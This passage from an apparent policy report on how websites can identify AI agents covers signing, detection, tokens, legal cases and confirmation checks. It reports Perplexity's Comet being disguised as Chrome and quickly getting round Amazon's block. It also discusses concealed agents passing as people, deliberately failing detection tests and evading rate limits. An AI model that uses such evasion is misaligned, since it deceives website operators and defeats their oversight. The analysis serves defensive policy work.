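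The missing signature would not have stood out to the package repository either. Programmers often upload packages with automatic tools, which do not sign as agents, so a repository that flagged every unsigned program would flag much of its ordinary traffic. For the companies whose systems the models entered, the break-in itself was a more direct sign of trouble.

Signatures on the requests would have helped mainly afterwards, by giving the repository and the affected companies a name to contact as soon as they noticed something wrong. A signature would not have made the package any less malicious, and a website that trusted the name might even have examined the package less closely.

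### A name, a key and a log

Supporters of signing can reply that a concealed agent that signs still leaves evidence. The website has a name (an address), a key and a log of what the agent did. Meunier and Major list auditing among the uses of their protocol, since a site can group its logs by signer. They also forbid signatures based on a shared secret, partly because either side could have produced them. With a key pair, the operator can't plausibly accuse the website of inventing the signature.

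Even with this evidence, an operator can deny having sent a logged request, because someone may have replayed it or stolen the key, and the draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The evidence also disappears if nobody saves it. Operators remove expired keys from their directories, and the draft advises them to list only the keys they are using, so an investigator who looks a year later may find no trace of the key. The website would need to have kept the signed request and a copy of the directory, preferably one that the directory's server had signed and dated.

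The name is more useful if the concealed agent signed through a platform, because it then leads to a company that probably has the customer's account and payment details. If the agent signed under a new address, the name may lead only to a domain that its owner has since abandoned. So the reply is most convincing for agents on platforms, which are also the ones a website is least likely to find by itself.

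The platform must still have kept its own records and be willing to search them. Web Bot Auth doesn't require either, and its keys aren't meant to identify individual users. Someone also needs a reason to investigate, such as a fraud or a break-in. A concealed agent that signs through a large platform and makes ordinary purchases doesn't give anyone that reason.

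## What would make signing close to universal?

Flagging unsigned agents is useful only if nearly all honest operators sign. By a rough estimate, only about one agent request in six carried a signature in October 2026. Economic theory gives some reason to expect the other operators to sign voluntarily, because those that don't sign look worse as more of the others do.

### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed how this can happen among sellers. Suppose boots range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, every seller can prove their boots' quality at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a pair to be worth.

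1. If no seller proves anything, buyers pay 50, the average.
2. Sellers with boots above 50 can charge more by proving it, so they do.
3. Buyers realise that the silent sellers all have boots below 50, and offer them 25.
4. Sellers above 25 now gain by proving their quality too, and the offer to the rest falls to 12.5.

Economists call it unravelling when sellers disclose their quality, best first, until only the very worst have nothing to gain from disclosure. Among agents, the best-behaved would sign first, websites would then treat unsigned agents with more suspicion, and the next-best would sign to avoid that suspicion.

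The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap and hard to fake. Buyers must also draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and they often don't. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people who received no report from a sender were not suspicious enough, so senders with fairly poor results gained by not reporting them.

A more serious problem for agents is that silence counts against a seller only if buyers know the seller could have disclosed something. Dye (1985) showed that if some sellers have no information, sellers with bad news can hide among them. On the web, human visitors have no agent identity to disclose, so undeclared agents can hide among them.

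A small model shows how much this matters. Each visitor has a score for how much a shop would want to serve them if it knew exactly who they were. People make up 70% of visitors and all score 80. The rest are agents, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The shop treats a signed agent according to the agent's own score, which assumes that the shop knows every signer's record. It treats an unsigned visitor according to the average score of all the unsigned visitors that look the same to it. An agent signs if that gets it better treatment on average.

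| What the shop can recognise | Agents that gain by signing |
|---|---|
| There are no people among the visitors | Nearly all |
| A detector catches 90% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 1% of people | 75% |
| A detector catches 30% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 1% of people | 39% |
| The shop has no detector | 30% |

With no detector, the average unsigned visitor scores about 70, mostly because human visitors raise the average. Even a respectable agent that scores 60 therefore does better by staying unsigned and passing for a person. The scores are invented, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Unravelling stalls wherever agents can benefit from the reputation of human customers, and local agents can do this most easily because they are the hardest to recognise.

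The result also depends on how highly the shop rates agents. If the best agent scored only 60, an unsigned visitor would score 65 on average when no agent signed. Without a detector, every agent, including the honest ones, would then be better off not signing.

### Do users, agents and websites all gain?

Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to the IETF in Madrid by the team behind a widely used CAPTCHA service, is more optimistic. It argues that "incentives are aligned" because users want to automate their tasks, agents need to succeed at them, and websites want customers, including those who come through agents. It identifies the companies that fight abuse as the obstacle, because they treat all automation as suspect and agents as "guilty by association".

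Identification would let those companies treat honest agents better. Google also wanted a way to tell an operator that a visit by its agent had been abusive, so that the operator could deal with the user responsible. The operator would have its own reason to act, since bad users damage its reputation with every website.

This describes website owners who want agents and fear only abuse well. But some owners don't want certain agents at all, however well they behave, and a signature makes those agents easier to refuse. Cloudflare's default settings for new customers already block agents, including those that sign, on pages with advertisements.

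*Towards an Agent-First Web* argues that an agent acting for a person should have the same right of access as that person. Agents would state in their request headers who they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do, and in return websites would limit the rate of their requests instead of blocking them. Operators would then have much less to fear from declaring their agents. However, a website could still block a declared agent, so the proposal would need some way to enforce the websites' commitment, as well as signatures to make the declarations reliable.

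South says that protecting the open web from "lockdown" will require reliable authentication of web agents, which gives websites and agent companies a longer-term reason to cooperate. If websites can't tell which agents to trust, more of them may put their pages behind logins. But that loss would be shared, and a single operator can't prevent it by signing. The white paper also warns that companies might each build their own identity system, and developers would then have to repeat their work for each one. A small operator could reasonably wait to see which system becomes standard.

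### Three earlier attempts

Email, telephone calls and websites all began without reliable proof of who was at the other end. In each case, somebody with power over the system eventually pushed for such proof.

Email servers could long put any sender's address on a message. To counter this, SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature that the recipient checks with a key the domain publishes, and DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees. All three existed for years before most senders had to use them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require them of bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 65%. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail service in 2025.

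Spammers can meet these requirements as well as anyone, because a domain is cheap and its owner can authenticate whatever they send from it. Even before the 2024 rules, 89% of unwanted messages passed at least one of the three checks, according to Cloudflare's 2023 phishing report.

**Telephone calls.** In the United States, a 2019 law led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the caller's phone company signs the call. The company grades the call A if it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, B if it knows only the customer, and C if it knows only where the call entered its network. Large companies had to comply by the end of June 2021, and most smaller ones by 2023.

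Fewer than half of phone calls still had a signature on arrival in 2024, according to TransNexus, which sells call authentication software. The signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses an older network loses it. TransNexus also found robocalls, which are automated and often fraudulent, among signed calls of every grade. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a fake recording of President Biden's voice from a number that belonged to somebody else. The phone company Lingo Telecom gave those calls grade A and later paid a $1 million penalty.

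**Websites.** To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate for its domain. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing these certificates automatically and for free in late 2015. From July 2018, Google's Chrome browser labelled every page without HTTPS "Not secure". According to Google, the share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020, and has changed little since.

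Fraudsters also got certificates. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, reported that 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS at the end of 2020. Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar in 2023, partly because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy.

| System | Who imposed it | Coverage | Response of bad actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | Google and Yahoo, for bulk senders | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail in 2024 | Authenticated mail from their own domains |
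| STIR/SHAKEN | The FCC, under a 2019 law | Fewer than half of calls signed on arrival in 2024 | Found phone companies that would sign their calls |
| HTTPS | Browser makers, through warnings | 95% to 99% of pages loaded in Chrome | Got free certificates |

Whether honest parties could comply mattered more than whether the law required it. Chrome and Gmail could treat failure as a fault because every website and bulk sender was able to comply. Phone companies can't safely reject unsigned calls because many come from honest callers on old equipment. A shop is in much the same position with unsigned visits, because many come from human customers.

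These systems also leave the signing to intermediaries. People who send email don't handle DKIM keys, and callers don't sign their own calls. A hosted agent has an obvious intermediary, the company whose servers it runs on, but local agents have no equivalent. A few hosting companies account for most recognised agent traffic, and a few large retailers or filtering companies could set conditions for hosted agents similar to the email rules, so those rules are an encouraging precedent for hosted agents.

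Bad actors adopted all three systems, and concealed agents that sign pose the same problem. HTTPS still protects passwords on the way to honest sites, and email authentication still makes it harder to impersonate a particular bank. But these systems did far less to make the remaining unauthenticated traffic a useful place to look for criminals.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has gone furthest in using the courts to make an agent identify itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon on 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome while Comet's AI assistant shopped in customers' accounts. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to act openly. According to the letter, Amazon asked Perplexity to comply in August 2025, Perplexity refused, Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity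 released a version of Comet that got round it.

Kaba gives both security and commercial reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. The security reasons include reports that attackers could hijack Comet. The commercial reasons are that Comet might not choose the best price and didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. In the letter, Kaba also demands that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decides about agents in its store, so Amazon could still turn away an agent that declared itself.

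Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later, on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

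On 4 August the appeals court threw the injunction out. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the process the judges examined:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
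4. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and Comet carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either law. The court distinguished Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, whose own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It was also concerned that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

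The court did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. It limited the ruling to the two hacking laws and the evidence so far, and left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September.

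The dispute then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the statement concerned how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could undermine the ruling, which rests on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with the store.

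For now, the ruling gives developers a reason to avoid building the agents that are easiest to identify. Agents that don't relay their traffic through the user's computer carry more legal risk, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, likewise sees a powerful incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. If developers do so, more agents will look like their users, and websites will have more trouble noticing those that don't sign.

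### Can a website require it by contract?

A large website can act against an agent without going to court, as Amazon did with Muse, Meta's hosted agent. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. From the evening of 20 September 2026, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions they had agreed to as customers. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

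Muse began to sign some of its requests about three weeks after the block. The block may have prompted this, but Rijo reports that Meta's search crawler, which has nothing to do with shopping at Amazon, began signing at the same time. Signing would also address only one of Amazon's complaints. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, and Amazon had decided not to.

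Amazon could block Muse even without a signature, so the block gave Meta little reason to keep Muse undeclared. An operator whose agents are harder to recognise has more to lose by signing, so signing is attractive only if the website is reasonably likely to admit its agents.

Contract terms can bind the users of some agents that technical blocks can't stop. A customer who runs an open-source agent in their own account has accepted the shop's conditions, whoever wrote the software. But the shop first has to notice the agent, and suing customers for using one would be expensive and unpopular. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, a law professor, adds that if many websites had such terms, people could face serious liability merely for not checking each site's rules before visiting. Closing the customer's account is a more realistic penalty, but the shop would still have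 to detect the agent.

### Does the law require agents to declare themselves?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to disclose. Since August 2026, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The duty is owed to "natural persons", meaning human beings. An agent that negotiates with a salesperson by email would probably have to disclose what it is, but an agent that loads a product page and fills in a form is dealing with a server, and the wording does not appear to require disclosure to that server or the company that owns it.

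California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower in a different way. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law's definition of a person includes companies, so a shop could in principle be the one misled. But an agent that buys boots without declaring itself isn't trying to persuade the shop of anything. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, which would exclude a customer's ordinary account that an agent uses occasionally.

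Neither law requires a signature. An agent could satisfy both by writing "I am an AI assistant" in a chat window, and its web requests would look the same as before. A legislature could require operators to declare their agents to websites, and regulators could enforce this against companies such as OpenAI and Meta, whose agents are well known. The telephone rules suggest that a legal duty works less well when the technology doesn't reach everyone.

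### Open-source agents

The hardest agents to include would be those that anyone can download, alter and run at home. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so a similar European duty to sign could apply to the developers of an open-source agent. However, the Act's obligations for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Any user could also delete the signing code, and a regulator would have no practical way to find out.

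Many of these users probably don't sign because it is a nuisance, not because they want to hide. The developers of an open-source agent can't include a private key in the program, since anyone could copy it from the published files and sign as that agent. Each user would need their own private key and a web address at which to publish the matching public key, which is a lot to ask of someone who just wants help with shopping. A personal address would also let websites track that user.

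In their Madrid slides, Google's engineers called self-hosted agents "likely" and asked for a mechanism that works for them too, to lower the barrier for developers, but listed it as something nice to have in the future. Open-source agents can sign their requests. In August 2025, Cloudflare was already recognising one of them, Goose, by its signatures.

The approach that helped spread HTTPS seems more promising than legislation. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic before browser warnings made HTTPS necessary. A similar service for agents could sign requests for many users under one address, and popular open-source agents could use it by default. Most people leave default settings alone, so this might bring in a large share of honest users without requiring anyone to sign. The service would have to limit abuse, or websites would soon distrust its address. Its operator would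 also see which sites users visit unless the service were designed to prevent that.

Users would also need a reason to leave the setting on. Websites could offer signed agents fewer CAPTCHAs or higher purchase limits, and card networks could extend the protection American Express already gives against registered agents' mistakes. These rewards would work best at shops that welcome agents, because an honest customer who wants to keep using an agent at a shop that bans them has a strong reason to switch the signature off.

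## How can a flagged visitor be checked?

In the worked example where every honest agent signs, the shops flag 7,890 of their million sessions. Of these, 900 come from concealed agents and 6,990 from people, so any check would mostly burden people. A shop would therefore start with checks that a person barely notices and keep slower ones for the cases that remain.

### From a signature request to a human reviewer

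The lightest check is to ask the visitor's software to sign its request. This clears honest agents that can sign but did not. The example has no such agents left, so the check would clear nobody, and if the shops asked for a signature by refusing the request, 6,990 people would see an error page. The check is more useful while signing is still spreading. At a signing rate of 99%, the shops flag 2,700 unsigned honest agents, and some of them may be able to sign when asked.

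A shop can also slow the visitor down, which limits what a program can do in bulk but doesn't show who the visitor is. With a delay of two seconds a page, copying a 50,000-page catalogue would take nearly 28 hours longer. If the people flagged by mistake viewed ten pages each, they would lose 20 seconds apiece, or about 39 hours in total. An agent that views ten pages and buys one pair of shoes would also lose only 20 seconds. A CAPTCHA would do little more, because bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, according to Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser.

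Next, the shop can message the account holder and ask whether they want the order. A "yes" shows that whoever controls that phone or inbox approves, but not who or what filled the basket. This check therefore helps against thieves and against agents that exceed their instructions. If replying takes 30 seconds, the 6,990 people spend about 58 hours on it in total, but lost sales may cost the shops more. In Cloudflare's June 2026 announcement of a new token scheme, Ilya Grigorik of Shopify, which hosts online shops, warns that any extra challenge or false positive can make a buyer abandon a purchase. If one person in 20 gave up, the shops would lose about 350 orders.

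A passkey or a bank's 3-D Secure check gives stronger evidence that the right person approved the purchase, but a user can touch the fingerprint reader and then let the agent continue. Loosemore advises services to treat even a valid login session as evidence of control over an account, not as proof that a human performed the action. The check takes seconds for someone with a working passkey, but someone who has lost their phone or never set up a passkey may be unable to buy anything.

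A human reviewer can notice things that an automatic check might miss, such as a customer's habit of buying the same boots every winter, and can phone the customer. The reviewer still can't see who is at the keyboard. A customer flagged by mistake may wait a day for their order while a stranger reads their purchase history. Reviewing every flag would take about 660 hours, so reviewers could handle only the flags that the other checks leave unresolved.

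Suppose the shops ask every flagged visitor to confirm by phone and send those who don't to reviewers. If 95% of the people and the users of 90% of the concealed agents confirm, about 350 people and 90 concealed agents remain. Reviewing them takes 37 hours, and one case in five is a concealed agent, up from one in nine among all flagged visitors. But the shops have cleared 810 of the 900 concealed agents, because those agents' users wanted the purchases. Confirmation is a good way to find agents that act without permission, but not agents whose users are content to keep them hidden.

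### Vetted agents without names

Some honest operators may refuse to sign because a signature lets every website recognise and single them out. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, July 2026) proposes a way for an automated client to prove that somebody has vetted it without revealing which client it is. The proposal is an early draft and has had little security analysis.

Suppose the shopping service Bootfinder uses the scheme:

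1. Bootfinder registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets clients against a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives Bootfinder an endorsement, a digital record that carries the anchor's signature.
3. Bootfinder's agent visits a shop for the first time. It keeps the endorsement to itself and sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the shop that the agent holds a valid endorsement from this anchor but reveals nothing about which one.
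4. The proof includes a number that depends on the endorsement, the shop's domain name and the current time window. If the agent redeems the same endorsement there twice in one window, the number repeats and the shop can refuse. A different shop would receive a different number, so the two shops couldn't use it to match their records.
5. The shop issues the agent a credential with a usage limit, say 500 requests.
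6. The agent presents the credential with its later requests. The shop can enforce the limit, but it can't use the credential to link those requests to each other or to Bootfinder.

Showing the separate credential takes far less computing and bandwidth than a zero-knowledge proof of this kind. Some parts are unfinished. Rescorla and Barnes note that in the protocol they build on, the number in step 4 doesn't yet appear to depend on the shop, so an agent might be unable to use one endorsement at several shops.

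The shop gives up the controls that depend on knowing who the visitor is, such as auditing one bot's behaviour or keeping lists of particular bots to allow or block. If one of an anchor's clients misbehaves, the shop can refuse further requests once that client reaches its limit, or turn away every client the anchor has vetted. It also has to give all of an anchor's clients the same limit. Rescorla and Barnes chose this to make it harder for websites to discriminate against individual bots.

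Operators could get around even the rate limit. If registration is cheap, an operator could register five times and make 2,500 requests instead of 500. Two operators that visit different sites could pool their allowances. Attacks that show up only as a pattern across many requests, such as trying out stolen passwords, also become harder to notice, although the shop can still look at IP addresses and browser fingerprints.

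The scheme could bring honest operators that value privacy out of the unsigned group. A concealed agent that satisfies an anchor could also leave that group, and the shop's logs would not contain its operator's address, as they would if it signed with Web Bot Auth.

### Private tokens for ordinary visitors

Similar cryptography could help people. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT would let a website that already knows a visitor vouch for them to other websites without revealing who the visitor is.

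PACT builds on Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol that let users of the Tor network, which hides IP addresses, solve one CAPTCHA and skip later ones. Apple has used the protocol since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which show that a visitor is using an approved device. Mozilla objects that wide use of Apple's version would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

Under PACT, any website could act as an anchor if it knows something about its users that an attacker can't easily copy, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. A newspaper, for example, could give each subscriber's browser an endorsement. When a subscriber first visits a boot shop, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from the shop's moderator, the party that sets the shop's rate limits. The shop may be its own moderator. The moderator learns that one of the anchors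 it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

The credential holds a hidden balance. The moderator can raise it after normal behaviour or lower it after suspicious behaviour, and learns only whether the balance passes a test. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft of the underlying protocol, gives the limit on abuse as X × E requests, where E is the number of endorsements an attacker has and X is the number of requests they can make with each resulting credential before losing it. With five endorsements and 200 requests per credential, an attacker can make 1,000 requests, so a shop should not trust so many anchors that one person can collect many endorsements.

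PACT was not in use at the end of July 2026, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). The IETF had a mailing list for the underlying protocol that month but no working group.

A token shows that a visitor is using the credential of somebody with a good record, but it doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard. Cloudflare's announcement overstates this when it describes the tokens as proof "that a human is in the loop". Schlesinger and colleagues intend an agent in a user's browser to be able to present that user's credential, and a website can't tell from the credential alone whether the user or the agent presented it. If the agent misbehaves, that counts against the user's credential.

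### How tokens would change the flags

Tokens could still reduce the number of people the shops flag. Wider signing by agents can't do this, which is why the chance that an alert is a concealed agent stops at 11.4% in the example. Suppose the shops stop flagging visitors with a valid token, and people with tokens look like software as often as people without them. The result depends on how many concealed agents can also present one:

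| People with tokens | Concealed agents with tokens | People flagged | Concealed agents flagged | Chance that an alert is a concealed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6,990 | 900 | 11.4% |
| 90% | None | 699 | 900 | 56% |
| 90% | 50% | 699 | 450 | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 699 | 90 | 11.4% |

If 90% of people have tokens and no concealed agent does, checking flagged visitors for tokens helps as much as using a detector that wrongly flags a tenth as many people. If concealed agents have tokens just as often as people do, the alerts are no more accurate, and shops miss most of the agents they used to flag. Local agents are the most likely to have tokens because they work in the browser where their user's credentials are stored. Tokens would therefore help most against hosted agents that have no access to a user's credentials.

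Schlesinger and colleagues also allow for separate anchors and credentials for agents, so that websites could tell agents from people. A concealed agent would have no reason to choose an agent's credential if it could use a person's.

### The privacy and exclusion objections

An endorsement carries information from one website to another, which privacy-focused browsers have spent a decade trying to prevent. If a shop learned that a visitor's endorsement came from a clinic's website, it would know something private about the visitor. PACT hides which anchor gave the endorsement among all those the moderator trusts, but this fails if the moderator trusts only one.

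A dishonest moderator could also use the hidden balance to identify visitors. It could give each visitor a different starting number, then repeatedly test whether the number is above zero and subtract one. A visitor who passes exactly 37 times must be the one who started with 37. Browsers can prevent this by limiting how many tests they answer in one visit. They have less control over timing, since a browser that pauses to fetch a new credential may reveal that the next credential it shows is the one it just fetched.

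Mozilla replies that websites already ask suspicious-looking visitors to log in, give an email address or turn off their VPN, and that a yes-or-no answer about a rate limit reveals much less. This is a good reply if websites drop those other demands when they adopt tokens. The protocol can't make them, and IP addresses and browser fingerprints would still be available for tracking.

The objection that tokens exclude people is harder to answer. A commentary published on rud.is (2026), a security researcher's website, describes a "ratchet effect". At first a token only saves its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors have tokens, each website has reason to be a little more suspicious of those without them, until they can hardly get in, although nobody decided to exclude them.

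The table shows how this could happen. When 56% of alerts are correct, a shop can justify much harsher checks than when 11.4% are. The 699 people it still flags would disproportionately include Tor users and people with old devices or unusual browsers, who might face the same suspicion at every site. The commentary adds archives, feed readers and researchers who scan the internet. These have no account with anyone who could vouch for them.

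Mozilla says a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they can today. But it also considers CAPTCHAs ineffective, so websites may not keep offering them. Cloudflare had conceded the general danger in April 2026, writing that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." It argues for building the system anyway, because websites are already restricting access by more invasive means. It proposes testing the system by whether anyone can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Cloudflare says the work should stop if approval by particular device makers becomes the only workable signal.

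The commentary on rud.is calls for firmer guarantees, including many independent issuers, a right of appeal and a promise never to penalise visitors without tokens. Shops could keep that promise while exempting token holders from flags, because visitors without tokens would be no more likely to be flagged than before. But outsiders would struggle to enforce the promise, because each shop sets its flagging thresholds privately.

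A market in tokens could push the system the same way. If people sold their endorsements to bot operators, websites might insist on anchors that check for approved hardware. Mozilla proposes to measure how much abuse comes through each anchor without exposing individual users, so that websites could drop the bad ones. In the July draft, Schlesinger and colleagues left the section on this as a placeholder. Whoever chose the acceptable anchors would also have the gatekeeping power that critics see in Cloudflare's bot list.

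### Testing for a language model

A service built for AI agents, by contrast, needs to admit them and keep out scripted bots. For *Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026), two researchers at Nankai University designed a test that a language model should pass and a simple script should fail.

The service fills a secret template with random names and values to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and a question about it. The report might describe the stock in several warehouses, and the question might be which one had the most left after a delivery. The service already has the answer because it chose the facts, but the visitor has to work it out from the text.

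Eight language models each attempted 100 of these challenges and got 96.5% right overall, with individual scores between 85% and 100%. Two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns got 21% and 4%. The models' median response times were between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds, and each challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). The service took about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer.

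A script that passes one time in five weakens the check, but a service could ask more questions. If results were independent, the better script would pass three in a row about 0.9% of the time. A model with 96.5% accuracy would pass all three 90% of the time, but the weakest model would do so only 61% of the time, so some honest agents would need another try.

The researchers also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour in a test shop. Twelve people used their own devices, alongside six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on a shopping task they hadn't seen in training. All their errors confused bots with agents, so no human visit was mislabelled, but the test set had only 24 human visits, from four people. Even if those visits were independent, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 12%.

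Passing the challenge shows only that something able to understand the report answered one question. The researchers acknowledge that a scripted bot could pay for a language model to answer and then continue on its own, but they argue that the cost could still discourage large-scale abuse. The scripts in the experiment were also simple, and an attacker who learned the templates could write a better one.

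The test is little use against a concealed agent in an ordinary shop, because an agent posing as a person can give a wrong answer on purpose. A right answer doesn't prove that the visitor is an agent either, since a person can also give one. The test would work better in a separate channel for agents, where every visitor claims to be an agent and a failure counts against that claim.

### Checking the action instead of the visitor

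In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore rejects the assumption that a service can detect agents. Loosemore therefore applies the limits used for hijacked agents, such as spending caps and fresh confirmations, to any important action, and adds a receipt.

Suppose the shops ask for confirmation of any order that is unusually large or going to a new address, and 2% of human sessions meet that condition. They would interrupt 13,980 people, twice as many as the detector flags by mistake. But those customers could see why the shop was asking, and nobody would be checked just for typing or moving the mouse in an unusual way. The rule would also cover a hijacked agent with a valid signature. The shops would have to send the question to the user's phone or another separate device, since an agent could click "yes" on one shown in its own session.

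A receipt and a cancellation period are even less of a burden on the customer. If an agent bought blue shoes instead of black, its user could cancel the order before the shop sent them. The shop would bear the cost of waiting, and the method works only for reversible actions. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that limits and records can work together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

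Controls on single actions also do little about volume. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. People were behind those objections, rather than agents acting alone, and each objection may have been legitimate. A spending cap or a confirmation step would not have reduced the workload, and Loosemore accepts that services will need other ways to handle it.
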